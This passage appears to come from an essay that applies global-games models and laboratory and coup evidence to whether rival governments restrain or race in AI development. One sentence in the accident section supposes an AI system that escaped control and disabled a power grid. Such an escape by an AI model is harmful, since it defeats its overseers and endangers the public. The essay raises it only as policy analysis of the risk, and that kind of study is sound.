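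| Visibly refuses first, with better evidence | None | None |

When a dominant member with worse evidence joins first, the others learn little from its choice about whether the pact will hold, but they no longer need to guess what it will do. Each small member still needs the same confidence that enough of the rest will join. If the dominant member refuses, only the remaining half can join, and 70 per cent of that half is 35 per cent of the whole.

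If the large member's evidence is much better than everyone else's, the small members ignore their own evidence and copy its choice. Its influence then comes from the others watching it and from its knowing this when it chooses, and its size makes no difference. A medium-sized country with the best AI safety institute in the world might have this influence if others trusted its judgment and could see it act on that judgment, although the model gives that role to a single player.

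In the model, small traders do best to wait and see what the large trader does, and the large trader does best to move first so that they can follow. The large trader also cannot undo its move. A dominant developer would come close to this if it shut down its largest training runs under inspection. Announcing a pause that it could drop a month later would not have the same effect, because the others would still have to guess whether it was going to race.

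Corsetti and colleagues were more cautious about less extreme cases. When the large trader is small, making it slightly larger may have no effect or may even make an attack less likely to succeed. If everyone's information is very accurate, an attack is never less likely to succeed than it would be with no large trader. With less accurate information, a large trader can make a currency's collapse less likely at some levels of economic strength and more likely at others.

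All of this assumes that the dominant member wants the pact to hold. Corsetti and colleagues noted that an investor with large holdings in a currency would rather an attack on it failed, and that the investor's presence would make attacks less likely even though it would join one it expected to succeed. Similarly, a developer that earns most from being ahead might prefer that a pact fail, but join one that was about to succeed to avoid being the only racer left facing sanctions. In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion, however, the frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway. Whether a leader helps or hinders a pact therefore depends on how secure its lead is.

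A dominant member could also work against a pact in secret, for example by supplying chips to countries that refuse to join. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) adds a large player to the currency model who can secretly pay to protect the fixed rate. This player acts only when the outcome is in doubt, because otherwise defending the currency is either not worthwhile or not needed. The small traders' willingness to attack depends on how much secret defence they expect, and the defence depends on how readily they attack. Several thresholds for attacking can therefore be stable at once, even though everyone has only private evidence.

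The worked example has exactly three such thresholds, but it is extreme. The cost of an attack is about 92 per cent of the payoff from success, and even without the secret defence only regimes with a strength below about 8 per cent fall. All three stable outcomes lie within that narrow range. If the defence is expensive enough, the large player never uses it and the single threshold returns. A pact therefore has reason to monitor what a reluctant leader does for countries outside it, because prospective members who merely suspect such help may refuse to join.

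## Adding public evidence and shared warnings

So far, every government and company has relied on evidence that the others cannot see. Suppose an international panel of scientists now publishes its own reading of the danger, y, which equals the true level plus an error with standard deviation τ. Both governments read it, each knows that the other has read it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Game theorists call this a public signal. Each government also still has its private reading, whose error has standard deviation σ.

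With σ at 5 and τ at 10, a government's best estimate puts 80 per cent of the weight on its own reading and 20 per cent on the panel's. The panel could still have a substantial effect, even though it adds little information.

### A reassuring report and an alarming one

If the panel reports a danger level of 30, a government whose own reading is 40 estimates the danger at 38. It expects its rival's reading to be about 38 too, and it sees a 62 per cent chance that the rival's reading is below 40, compared with 50 per cent without the panel. Restraining is then worse than racing by about 3.3, so the government races.

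The rival reasons the same way, so both governments need a reading above 40 before they will restrain. That makes each of them more likely to race, which raises the necessary reading again, until it settles at about 57. A government with that reading estimates the danger at 51.6, thinks there is a 79 per cent chance that its rival's reading is lower, and is indifferent between restraining and racing.

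An alarming report does the reverse:

| Panel's report (τ = 10) | Private reading needed for restraint | Reading needed if only the estimate of the danger changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 45 |
| 30 | 57 | 42.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 23 | 37.5 |
| 60 | 14 | 35 |

A falsely reassuring report can therefore do great harm. If the true danger level is 50 and there is no public evidence, both governments restrain 96 per cent of the time. If the panel mistakenly reports 30, both race 84 per cent of the time, although each has fairly good private evidence that the panel has understated the danger.

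The report must be public to have this effect. Suppose the panel's finding is 50, and a scientist privately briefs each government on it without telling either that the other has been briefed. A government with a reading of 35 then raises its estimate to 38 but still races, because it has no reason to think its rival's view has changed. If the panel publishes the same finding, that government restrains.

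### The publicity multiplier

The last column of the table shows how far the necessary reading would move if each government still thought its rival equally likely to restrain or race. A report of 30 would then raise it by only 2.5, but the actual rise is 17. Morris and Shin measure this difference with the publicity multiplier, which is the change in a private reading that would offset a small change in the public report, divided by the change that would be enough if only the estimate of the danger mattered. When the panel reports 40, each extra point in its report lowers the necessary private reading by 2.1 points instead of 0.25, so the multiplier is about 8.3.

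They use it to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central bank states the obvious. Each trader learns little about the economy from the announcement but a good deal about what other traders will now think. They also cite Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach that audience than smaller ones, and Chwe found that those who pay the premium tend to sell products, such as computers or beer, whose buyers care what other people buy.

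The effect of a panel report depends on how accurate the private readings are. If σ falls from 5 to 1, a report of 30 raises the necessary reading only from 40 to about 41. Morris and Shin write that the multiplier becomes very small in such cases, but by their formula it grows, to about 14 when the panel reports 40, while the total effect of the report shrinks.

A public report can matter even when it adds almost nothing to what each government knows. Suppose σ is 0.4 and τ is 4, so that the panel's report gets only 1 per cent of the weight. A report of 33.3 still raises the threshold from 40 to about 43. A government with a reading of 43 expects its rival's reading to be only 0.1 lower, but because the errors are as small as 0.4, the rival's reading is 56 per cent likely to be lower. This corresponds to a limiting case in Morris and Shin's survey, in which both kinds of error shrink to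 nothing but the public report keeps its influence. The 2001 copy gives the threshold in that case as 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their formula gives about 0.56. The figure of 0.7 would be right if the private errors were twice as large.

### When the public report is too good

Morris and Shin also worked out when public evidence brings back the two outcomes that private evidence had reduced to one. Their formula uses a scale on which 0 is the level where joint restraint becomes stable and 1 is the level where restraining is best whatever the rival does. In the running example those levels are 20 and 60, so a danger level θ becomes (θ − 20)/40, and both standard deviations are divided by 40. There is a single outcome for every possible public report if

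(σ²/τ⁴) · (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

With σ at 5 and τ at 10, the left side is 2.2 and the right side is about 6.3, so there is one outcome. The left side reaches 6.3 when τ falls to about 7.8, which is still larger than σ. A panel's report can therefore bring back both outcomes even if it is less precise than each government's own evidence.

Suppose τ is 5 and the panel reports 40. Two rules are then self-fulfilling, meaning that a government that expects its rival to follow the rule does best to follow it too. Under the first, governments restrain on any reading above 0. A government with a reading of 20 estimates the danger at 30, expects its rival to restrain, and restrains too. Under the second, governments race on any reading below 80. A government with a reading of 60 estimates the danger at 50, expects its rival to race, and races too.

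Two outcomes are possible only for some of the panel's findings:

| Panel's error (τ), with σ = 5 | Two outcomes are possible if the panel reports |
|---|---|
| 10 | never |
| 7 | 38.5 to 41.5 |
| 5 | 32 to 48 |
| 3 | 25 to 55 |
| 1 | 21 to 59 |

Below these ranges almost every government races, and above them almost every government restrains. As the panel becomes more accurate, the range of findings that allow either outcome grows until it covers nearly all of the middle range, from 20 to 60. This is the original problem of two stable outcomes under common knowledge. If the panel reports 45, both governments restrain on most readings when τ is 10 or 7, but they could equally well both race when τ is 3. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds the same kind of ambiguity in a broader model, in which a more precise public signal sometimes ensures a single outcome. It also finds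 that substantial open disagreement between the players' prior beliefs favours a single outcome.

When the stakes are higher, two outcomes are more likely to be possible. If L is 300 instead of 30, both become possible again once τ falls below about 29. The middle range is much wider at that L, so a public report that looks vague is precise relative to it.

These results depend on how likely each government thinks it is that its own reading is higher than its rival's. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, call this a rank belief and trace the single outcome to it. Players in a coordination game have only one reasonable choice if their rank beliefs are nearly common knowledge, however they formed them. Private evidence with a flat prior gives every government a rank belief of one half, whatever its reading. A public report breaks this pattern, because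 a government whose reading is above the report suspects that its reading is also higher than its rival's. It then behaves much as it would if it thought the rival's scientists were complacent.

A joint scientific panel therefore helps governments that want to restrain mainly when it reports a high danger level. If it reports a moderate level very precisely, the outcome depends on what the governments expect of each other, and they would also need an agreement on what to do.

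### Evidence that becomes public by itself

The theory's single outcome depends on private evidence, and an early objection was that private evidence rarely stays private. According to *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019), Atkeson in 2000 and Angeletos and Werning in 2006 pointed out that share prices publicly reveal some of what traders know, because each trader buys or sells on private information. The more accurate that information is, the more the price reveals, and when it is accurate enough, several outcomes become possible again. Hellwig (2002) also showed that public signals can have this effect. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) summarizes his result as showing that the outcome is unique when what everyone believed beforehand is vague enough relative to the private signals.

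In the running example, suppose that what each government's scientists learn also leaks in a blurred form, so that the error in the public evidence, τ, is always three times the error in the private evidence, σ. With σ at 5 and τ at 15, there is one outcome, but once σ falls below about 1.3, two outcomes are possible. With σ at 0.5, both are possible whenever the public evidence puts the danger between about 32 and 48. Better science on each side did not move the threshold in the earlier analysis, but it can remove the threshold altogether if it also leaks.

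No market price combines the two governments' secret assessments, so public evidence would have to come from other sources. Published safety evaluations are the closest match to a price, because the scientists who write them often do the secret work too, and the two improve together. Serious incidents are also public, but how much they reveal depends little on the quality of either side's science. Governments' visible conduct is a third source. For example, satellites can photograph the construction of very large data centres.

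*Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) distinguishes two effects of letting players partly see each other's actions. They learn about the facts behind those actions, and they can coordinate more easily because they also learn what the others are doing. A scientific report provides only the first kind of information. A government that sees its rival building at full speed lowers its own estimate of the danger, as in the repeated game, and also learns that the rival is racing. Both inferences lead it to race.

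Visible restraint works the same way in the other direction, if it is hard to undo. Suppose government A can stop openly and irreversibly before government B chooses. If A stops, B knows that A will not race, so B restrains at any danger level above 20. A can predict this if the errors are small. Between 20 and 60, A therefore expects a payoff of 0 if it stops and a loss of θ for both governments if it races, so it stops. Joint restraint then follows wherever it is stable. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022) reaches a similar result for a leader whose action others can see. In general, more than one outcome is possible. Under conditions that leave only one, the outcome is fully efficient if the leader knows the true state, and almost efficient if the leader has only a noisy signal.

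Most governments could not stop irreversibly, and the other side might notice a reversible stop too late. Faster detection helps only beyond a certain point, according to *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper discussed in the newsletter *Import AI 468* (Clark 2026). The paper models two firms that can stop but are unsure whether their rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. In that case, better detection can at first undermine immediate stopping by tempting firms to free-ride on each other. It restores immediate stopping only when it is fast enough to make stopping self-enforcing.

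Spying is another way for evidence to spread without becoming public. In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015) gave each player a private signal about the payoffs and another about what the other player had seen. When both signals are precise, several outcomes are possible, which differ in how much weight the players put on each signal when predicting each other. So if two intelligence services each stole the other's safety assessment, restraint and racing could both be possible outcomes again, even though nothing had been published.

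Published evaluations also reveal how capable each side's systems are, which can increase the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models two developers who can cut corners on safety to improve their chance of winning. If public information shows that their capabilities are far apart, they compete less, but if it shows that they are close, both cut corners. In highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory, public information is more dangerous than private information because the corner-cutting between close rivals outweighs the reduced competition between unequal ones. In less decisive races, public information is usually safer. Governments that want to share evidence of danger might therefore do better to publish what an AI system did wrong in a test than how it scored against its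 rivals.

### Why a rival doubts a warning

Often one government holds evidence that the other lacks. It could share that evidence, but its rival would have good reason to doubt it. In the running example, each government does better if the other restrains, whatever it does itself. At a danger level of 50, where A wants to restrain, B's restraint raises A's payoff from −55 to 0. At a danger level of 10, where A wants to race, B's restraint raises A's payoff from −10 to 5. B therefore knows that A would like it to be alarmed whether or not A's scientists have found anything alarming.

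*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing AI labs that each have a private system for detecting early signs of risk. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Even when one lab shows evidence of imminent danger, the two may fail to act together if the other suspects the evidence is exaggerated.

One of the model's two main results is a "hysteresis trap", after the engineering term for a system whose state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold for acting on risk, and even a compelling warning doesn't trigger a joint response. The running example has a similar trap if each government expects its rival to carry on as before. Two governments that are already racing stop only when the danger passes 60, while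 two that are already restraining start to race only when it drops below 20, so a warning that is more than strong enough to keep a pact together can still be far too weak to start one.

The other result is that selective disclosure, in which a lab shares only its most alarming evidence, can destroy trust in all the evidence it shares. Suppose A's scientists run 20 separate tests of the danger, each with an error of 5, and A passes on only the most alarming. If the true danger is 30, that test will read about 39 on average. B could correct for this if it knew A had run 20 tests, but it doesn't know whether A ran 20 or one. If B assumes the worst and subtracts 9 from every reading A sends, it will treat an honest reading of 45 as 36 and race.

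According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, presumably because a lab that expects its rival to repeat the test within months has little to gain by inflating the result. But the warnings that matter most would probably come from whoever was furthest ahead, about systems that nobody else could yet build. A could prove its case by handing over the system, but it would also give up its lead.

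To avoid that choice, governments need ways to check a claim without seeing everything behind it. In a June 2025 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that trusted, visible and confidential ways to verify claims about the most advanced AI could help limit escalation between countries. For the two governments, such a method should let B's own scientists run an agreed experiment on A's system, under A's supervision, and see the result at the same time as A. The result would then be a public signal, and A could not choose which run to show.

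An audience that does not suspect exaggeration reacts differently. Lukyanov and Makhmudova modelled a regime and an opposition leader who both try to shift citizens' readings of the regime's strength, which the citizens take at face value. Neither side tries to influence the citizens when the regime is clearly safe or clearly doomed. When it is near collapse, the regime gives up on propaganda and the opposition spends heavily, especially if the citizens' private signals are precise. A government could frighten a trusting rival into restraint in the same way, but probably only once, because the exaggeration would weaken every later warning.

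Evidence can also mislead because it is incomplete. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* compares AI companies with tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical firms, and notes that AI companies may have incentives to conceal or distort information about the risks of their products. Governments get much of their evidence from these companies. If companies in both countries understated the danger by 5 points and neither government allowed for it, both governments would restrain only when the true danger level was above 45.

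### Promises without proof

Governments can still talk when evidence is hard to share. Economists call statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs cheap talk. Such talk may change nothing, since a government that intends to race has good reason to promise restraint.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that communication can make an arms race much less likely. In their model, two countries decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows only its own inclination to arm. Nearly every country would most like neither side to arm, but would arm if it thought the other would. A few always prefer to arm. If the countries cannot communicate, this small minority is enough, under some conditions, to make an arms race certain, for much the same reason that racing spreads from low danger levels to higher ones in a global game.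 If they can talk first, and the chance of facing a country that always arms is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

That equilibrium is only one possibility, because governments have no reason to send honest messages if they expect them to be ignored. It also depends on almost every country preferring mutual restraint to arming alone. In the running example, both governments must be nearly certain that the danger is above 20, since below that level each would break its promise. The talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could therefore do more once both sides accept that the danger is at least moderate.

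Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) gives another reason to take such statements seriously. A country that comes to believe another is hostile may build arms, change its alliances or strike first. In Trager's model, which allows for these reactions, even statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. A government that declared AI a prize to be won whatever the consequences would give its rival a reason to speed up, so the rival can learn something when a government chooses not to declare this.

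### An accident that everyone sees

A serious accident is a warning that neither government can easily fake or hide. Tan expects such warnings to fail because the winner would still take everything. In the running example, an accident that both governments witness has a more mixed effect.

Suppose that public opinion among scientists starts out like a panel report of 30 with a τ of 10, so that each government restrains only on a private reading above 57. An accident then occurs that amounts to a second public report, also with a τ of 10. The effect depends on what people conclude from it:

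| Danger level that the accident suggests | Private reading needed for restraint afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20 (such failures are easy to contain) | 77 |
| 50 | 17 or 63, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 60 | 10 |

If the accident suggests a danger level of 60, a government with a private reading of 35 raises its estimate only from 34 to 38, but it switches from racing to restraining. It would have kept racing if the accident had happened in a secret laboratory, just as it would after the scientist's secret briefing.

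Diplomacy matters most in the middle row. An accident that suggests a danger level of 50 makes a pact possible but does not by itself produce one, so whichever expectation forms first is likely to last. The two governments would be wise to agree beforehand on how to respond to such an accident.

Tan's prediction holds if the stakes are closer to Tan's assumptions. If the loss from being left behind is 300 instead of 30, both governments keep racing after any of the three accidents. An accident can also raise the stakes. A system that escaped control and disabled a country's power grid would frighten both governments, but their armed forces might also learn from it how much they would lose by not having such a system. If that raised L from 30 to 50, the threshold without public evidence would rise from 40 to 60.

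### Should an alarmed government want a joint report?

A government with worrying private evidence has to decide whether to support a joint panel before it knows what the panel will find. Suppose the panel is honest and has a τ of 10, so that its findings are spread around the true danger level. Averaging over everything it might report gives these results:

| True danger level (σ = 5) | Evidence | Both restrain | Exactly one restrains | Both race |
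|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Private only | 3% | 27% | 71% |
| 35 | With panel | 19% | 9% | 72% |
| 40 | Private only | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 40 | With panel | 45% | 11% | 45% |
| 45 | Private only | 71% | 27% | 3% |
| 45 | With panel | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| 50 | Private only | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
| 50 | With panel | 91% | 4% | 5% |

At every danger level up to 45, the panel mainly leads the two governments to make the same choice, so that neither is left restraining alone. Near the threshold, this makes joint restraint and joint racing more likely by equal amounts. At 35, the panel makes joint restraint much more likely, because a panel that overstates the danger can produce a pact that private evidence would almost never support. At 50, it does slightly more harm than good, because private evidence would have been enough for joint restraint and the panel's errors can only make it less likely.

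So a government that thinks the danger is moderate has more to gain from a joint panel than one that thinks it severe. A government already certain that the danger is extreme can still gain if its rival has seen much less evidence, but it should worry about when the panel reports. An early, cautious report that put the danger at 30 would make both governments less willing to restrain, and a second panel of the same quality would have to report more than about 50 to offset that effect. Scientists who expect their estimates to rise as they learn more can reduce this risk by publishing an uncertainty range with the estimate, since governments give a vague reassurance less weight than a precise one.

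## Checking the predictions against observed behaviour

The thresholds calculated so far apply to governments that weigh their evidence correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Nobody can rerun an AI race to test whether real governments would do this, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which economists pay students to play coordination games. One option, which stands in for racing, gives a fairly secure payoff. The other, which stands in for restraint, pays more if enough people choose it and little or nothing if they don't. A student with a low threshold is like a government that restrains on modest evidence of danger.

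### Groups of fifteen

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels reported the main experiment on the model in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004) and gave the detailed figures in their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001). They recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona and ran 25 sessions with 15 players each.

In every decision, a student chose between option A, which paid a fixed amount, and option B, which paid Y points if enough of the 15 students chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y made B more valuable and lowered the number of students it needed. In most sessions, B needed ten students when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60. Everybody saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private hint within 10 points of Y. Each student made 160 decisions, in 16 rounds of ten, and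 learned after every round what Y had been and how many people had chosen B.

Option A paid 20 points in half of the rounds and 50 in the other half. When it paid 20, all 15 students would have gained by choosing B together whenever Y was above 20, so 20 is the payoff-dominant threshold. But in most sessions a student could be sure that B would pay only when Y was above 76, where one person was enough. Between those levels the right choice depended on the others. Heinemann and colleagues also varied how many students B needed:

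| Payoff of A | Students needed for B | Payoff-dominant threshold | Predicted threshold, private hints | Measured, private hints | Measured, Y known to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fewer | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | More | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | Fewer | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | More | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

The rows marked "fewer" rest on only two sessions for each kind of information, and the others on nine or ten.

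The students' behaviour largely matched the most basic prediction. About 92 per cent of their strategies fitted a sensible threshold, with A below it and B above it, and the share was about the same under both kinds of information. The students learned this partly through experience, as about 11 of the 15 behaved this way in the first round and nearly 13 did after one round of feedback.

The payoffs also moved the thresholds in the predicted direction. Requiring more students for B makes each student depend more on the rest, but it does not change the level of Y at which everyone would gain by choosing B. The extra requirement raised the measured threshold by about 12 points when A paid 20, but made almost no difference when A paid 50. In the running example, L, the loss from being left behind, works in much the same way, so the first result supports the prediction that a higher L raises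 the threshold.

The theory was less accurate about the exact numbers. With private hints, its prediction was close when A paid 20. When A paid 50, students chose B at levels of Y 6 to 9 points below the predicted threshold, so they were more willing to rely on each other than the theory predicts.

### When everybody sees the same number

The theory's most distinctive claim is that common knowledge brings back two possible outcomes, making behaviour hard to predict. Heinemann and colleagues found little sign of this. In 24 of the 26 cases where everyone could see Y, a single dividing line separated the levels at which B succeeded from those at which it failed. This happened in only 9 of the 24 cases with private hints, partly because errors in the hints blur the line by themselves.

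Common information did lower the level of Y at which B succeeded, but only by about 2.5 points. This moved groups towards the outcome that was better for everyone. An accurate joint report on AI danger might therefore be less risky than the previous section's calculations suggest, at least when it puts the danger in the range where joint restraint is stable.

This reassurance is limited because the dividing line, though steady within each group, differed between groups. In the nine sessions where everyone saw Y, A paid 20 and B needed more students, groups settled between about 33 and 48. With private hints, the ten comparable groups settled between about 38 and 50. Someone who had watched a group play for a few rounds could predict its choices well, but nobody could have said beforehand whether it would choose B at 40. The governments are a single pair with no earlier rounds to watch, so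 the same uncertainty applies to them.

Heinemann and colleagues also found that the students' choices when everyone saw Y best fitted a belief that each of the other students would choose B with a probability of about two-thirds. This belief predicted the success point to within 2 points in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for the model's rule that a player at the threshold thinks every share of the others is equally likely to choose B. Heinemann and colleagues warned that the comparison favoured the two-thirds figure, because they had picked it after seeing the data. If two governments each thought the other had a two-thirds chance of restraining, the threshold in the running example would fall from 40 to about 33.

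Students who first played with A paying 50 later set thresholds about 5 points lower when A paid 20 than students who started with A paying 20. Cooperation is easier when A pays 50, because B needs fewer people at the levels of Y where it starts to be worthwhile. One explanation from Heinemann and colleagues is that success in the easier game made students trust the group more. If so, two governments might do well to begin with a pact that both can easily keep, such as notifying each other of accidents, before attempting a more demanding one.

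Large groups found full agreement very hard. Heinemann and colleagues never saw a group settle on an outcome that needed more than 12 of its 15 members. They also summarize earlier experiments by John Van Huyck and co-authors in which success required everyone. Groups of 14 to 16 never did better than the most cautious outcome, while pairs usually reached the best one. These results fit the model's prediction that a pact becomes harder to sustain as it gains members if one defector can ruin it.

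### Pairs that had to learn

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) uses the game that comes closest to two governments with private evidence. Two players chose at the same time. Option A paid X whatever the other player did, and option B paid 80 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. X was equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and each player saw only a signal that narrowed X to two or three neighbouring values.

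When X is 50, both players would be better off if both chose B. When X is 90, A is better whatever the other player does, and step-by-step reasoning from there extends the choice of A to lower values, as it does for racing in the running example. After four steps, A is the only sensible choice on every signal. The same reasoning cannot lead to B, because B is never the best choice against a partner who chooses A. The game therefore resembles the case in which a lone racer creates all the danger, where the model can predict with certainty that a race will happen, but not that restraint will.

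The students played 50 rounds against changing opponents in groups of eight. When they saw the signal that pointed to the lowest X, where B was most tempting, the share choosing B fell to about 12 per cent in the final rounds, as the theory predicts. But the fall took about 30 rounds. The students' written comments gave no sign that they had reasoned through the steps. They seemed to have learned to avoid B after choosing it and getting nothing.

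Cabrales and colleagues then cut the gain from choosing correctly to 40 per cent of its earlier size, without changing how confident a player had to be in the partner for B to be worthwhile. At the lowest level that confidence was 62.5 per cent, the same as a government in the running example needs at a danger level of 35. In theory the change makes no difference, but of the eight groups that played this version with private signals, four ended up choosing A and two B, while two were still divided after 50 rounds.

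The second version also resembles the governments' choice in a way the first does not. A player who chose A when the partner chose B received 68 to 84 points, compared with 20 to 36 in the first version, just as a government gains more by racing if its rival restrains. Following earlier research on learning, Cabrales and colleagues attributed the different results to the smaller losses from mistakes, but the higher payoff was introduced at the same time.

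High stakes helped these students only because they could lose, notice and try again. In the first five rounds, students with private signals were about as likely to choose B as students who knew X exactly. So the very serious consequences of mistakes about AI don't by themselves support the theory.

### More exact signals made people bolder

In the model, better private science makes two governments that face a moderate danger more certain to race. An experiment on this point found the opposite. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino paired up 202 students at New York University for 50 rounds. One option paid nothing. The other, risky option cost 18 and returned an amount θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was above 0 and both players chose it. (Here θ is a return, not a danger.) A pair would have earned the most by both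 choosing the risky option whenever θ was above 18. The risk-dominant threshold was 36.

Students saw θ either exactly or with an error whose standard deviation was 1, 10 or 20. The average θ was 50, at which joint risk-taking pays well. Players with poor signals should rely on this average and take more risks. As signals become more precise, players should rely on them instead and become more cautious, with thresholds rising towards 36. Some students also stated their beliefs about θ and about their partner's choice.

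| Error in signals | Predicted threshold | Measured threshold | Measured threshold when students also stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (two outcomes possible) | 22.1 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

Students with the most precise signals were the most willing to take the risky action. Among students who stated their beliefs, the ranking of signal precisions by willingness to take that action was the exact reverse of the predicted one. When students saw θ exactly, more than three-quarters of them set their threshold at 18, the best level for the pair.

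The students' stated beliefs show where the theory went wrong. Students estimated θ well, especially when their signals were good. But they were more optimistic about their partner than the theory predicts when signals were exact, and more pessimistic when signals were poor. Szkup and Trevino call these departures from the theory "sentiments", though partners did behave roughly as the students expected. In the treatment with an error of 1, pairs earned 34.5 points on average, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory.

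Suppose the governments' threshold fell between the best possible level and the risk-dominant one in the same proportion as the students' did with an error of 1. In the running example those levels are 20 and 40, so the threshold would be about 31 on one set of results and about 21 on the other, instead of 40. At a danger level of 30, the model predicts that two governments with excellent evidence would almost certainly race. With a threshold of 31 they would be roughly evenly balanced between restraining and racing, and with a threshold of 21 they would almost certainly restrain.

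I would not rely on those figures, and Szkup and Trevino claim only the direction of the effect. Pairs also coordinate more easily than larger groups. The students kept the same partner for all 50 rounds, which may have helped them, although thresholds were similar in a check with changing partners and an error of 1. Most importantly, both students knew that the other's signal was as good as their own. A government can become much surer of its own evidence without learning how good its rival's is, and there is no reason to expect the same optimism in that case. The result therefore supports joint improvements in science that each side can see the other making.

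Cabrales and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their first game, where players with private signals gradually gave up on the better outcome. This may be because the risky option never succeeded without the partner in that game, but sometimes did in Szkup and Trevino's.

Szkup and Trevino also tried to explain the results with rival models in which players make random mistakes, neglect what others know, or dislike risk. Most of these wrongly predicted that thresholds would approach 36 as signals became exact. A model in which players reason only a fixed number of steps could fit the results, but only with the assumption that this number depends on the quality of the signals in a particular way.

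Limited reasoning does matter elsewhere. Heinemann and colleagues cited experiments in which people got no further than about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the running example, three rounds of reasoning would leave readings between about 34 and 46 undecided. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) cite similar evidence from later laboratory work: a 2024 study by Heinemann found only limited support for the model's choice between outcomes, and a 2021 study by Helland and co-authors found that step-by-step reasoning of limited depth often explained behaviour better.

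### Public signals, useful and useless

In the model, a public report moves governments much more than its information justifies, because of the publicity multiplier. The evidence on whether people respond this way is mixed. Camille Cornand repeated the experiment with groups of fifteen but added a public signal to the private ones. As Cabrales and colleagues summarize her results, players relied more on the public signal. But Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, found that people rely too much on private information when they play against others, though not when they face a similar decision alone. If governments trusted their own secret assessments this much, a joint panel's report would move them less than the formulas suggest, whether it was reassuring or alarming.

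Public messages can affect behaviour even when they contain no information. Heinemann and Moradi (2018), in *Sunspots in Global Games*, tested this with a sunspot, a signal unrelated to the payoffs that people may follow because they think others will. Students chose between a safe option and one that paid only if enough others chose it. Before deciding, each could pay a small fee to read a message that said either "Choose A" or "Choose B". Everyone who paid saw the same message, and everyone knew that the computer had picked it at random.

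In theory, nobody should buy the message, let alone obey it, when private evidence is accurate enough. Most groups ended up ignoring it, but in about a third of them, following the message eventually became the most common strategy for some middle range of signals. On average, students thought about twice as many others followed it as actually did. The range over which they might follow it was wider when private signals were poor, but no wider with accurate private signals than when everyone knew the facts.

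Heinemann and Moradi explain this by changing the model so that a player may believe that some others will obey the message. When the evidence is close to the threshold, such a player may do best to obey it too, even if those followers do not exist. Two governments in that position could likewise respond to the mood of a summit, or to a rumour that neither believes, as long as each thinks that it will influence the other. Better evidence on both sides would reduce this risk, though Heinemann and Moradi's results suggest that it would not remove it.

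### Coups

Baker and colleagues applied the model to coup plotters, who risked far more than students in paid experiments do. The data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, or 10,764 country-years. Coup attempts occurred in 839 of these, and 376 succeeded.

In Baker and colleagues' model, a coup attempt takes place if its expected benefits to those who join are positive. The attempt is then a regime-change game like the one speculators play against a currency, in which each potential participant has a private reading of the regime's strength. The researchers estimated the benefits and the regime's strength from data on each country's income, growth, political institutions and other features. Their method, simulated maximum likelihood, looks for the values that make the observed history most probable, using random draws to approximate probabilities that are too complicated to calculate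 exactly.

The quality of people's information is harder to estimate, because nobody recorded what the plotters thought. Baker and colleagues inferred it from how many people took part. With nearly perfect information, almost everyone would join a coup that was going to succeed and almost nobody would join one that was going to fail. Popular failures and half-supported coups are therefore evidence of poor information. They treated coups that the data describe as conspiracies as having less than 10 per cent participation, and popular ones as having more than 90 per cent:

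| Participation | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 |
| In between | 254 | 305 |
| Strong | 11 | 71 |

With the spread of regime strength that everyone expected beforehand set at 1, the standard deviation of the error in private readings was about 1.02 in the simplest version and typically about 1.75 in versions that included the countries' characteristics. The model has a single outcome as long as this standard deviation is below about 2.51.

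By these estimates, private information was poor. With an error of 1.02, a plotter should give about half the weight to private evidence and half to what everybody already believed. With an error of 1.75, private evidence should get only about a quarter of the weight. If governments' secret assessments of AI were this noisy compared with the range of danger levels they had considered plausible, their earlier shared beliefs could move the threshold far from G + L.

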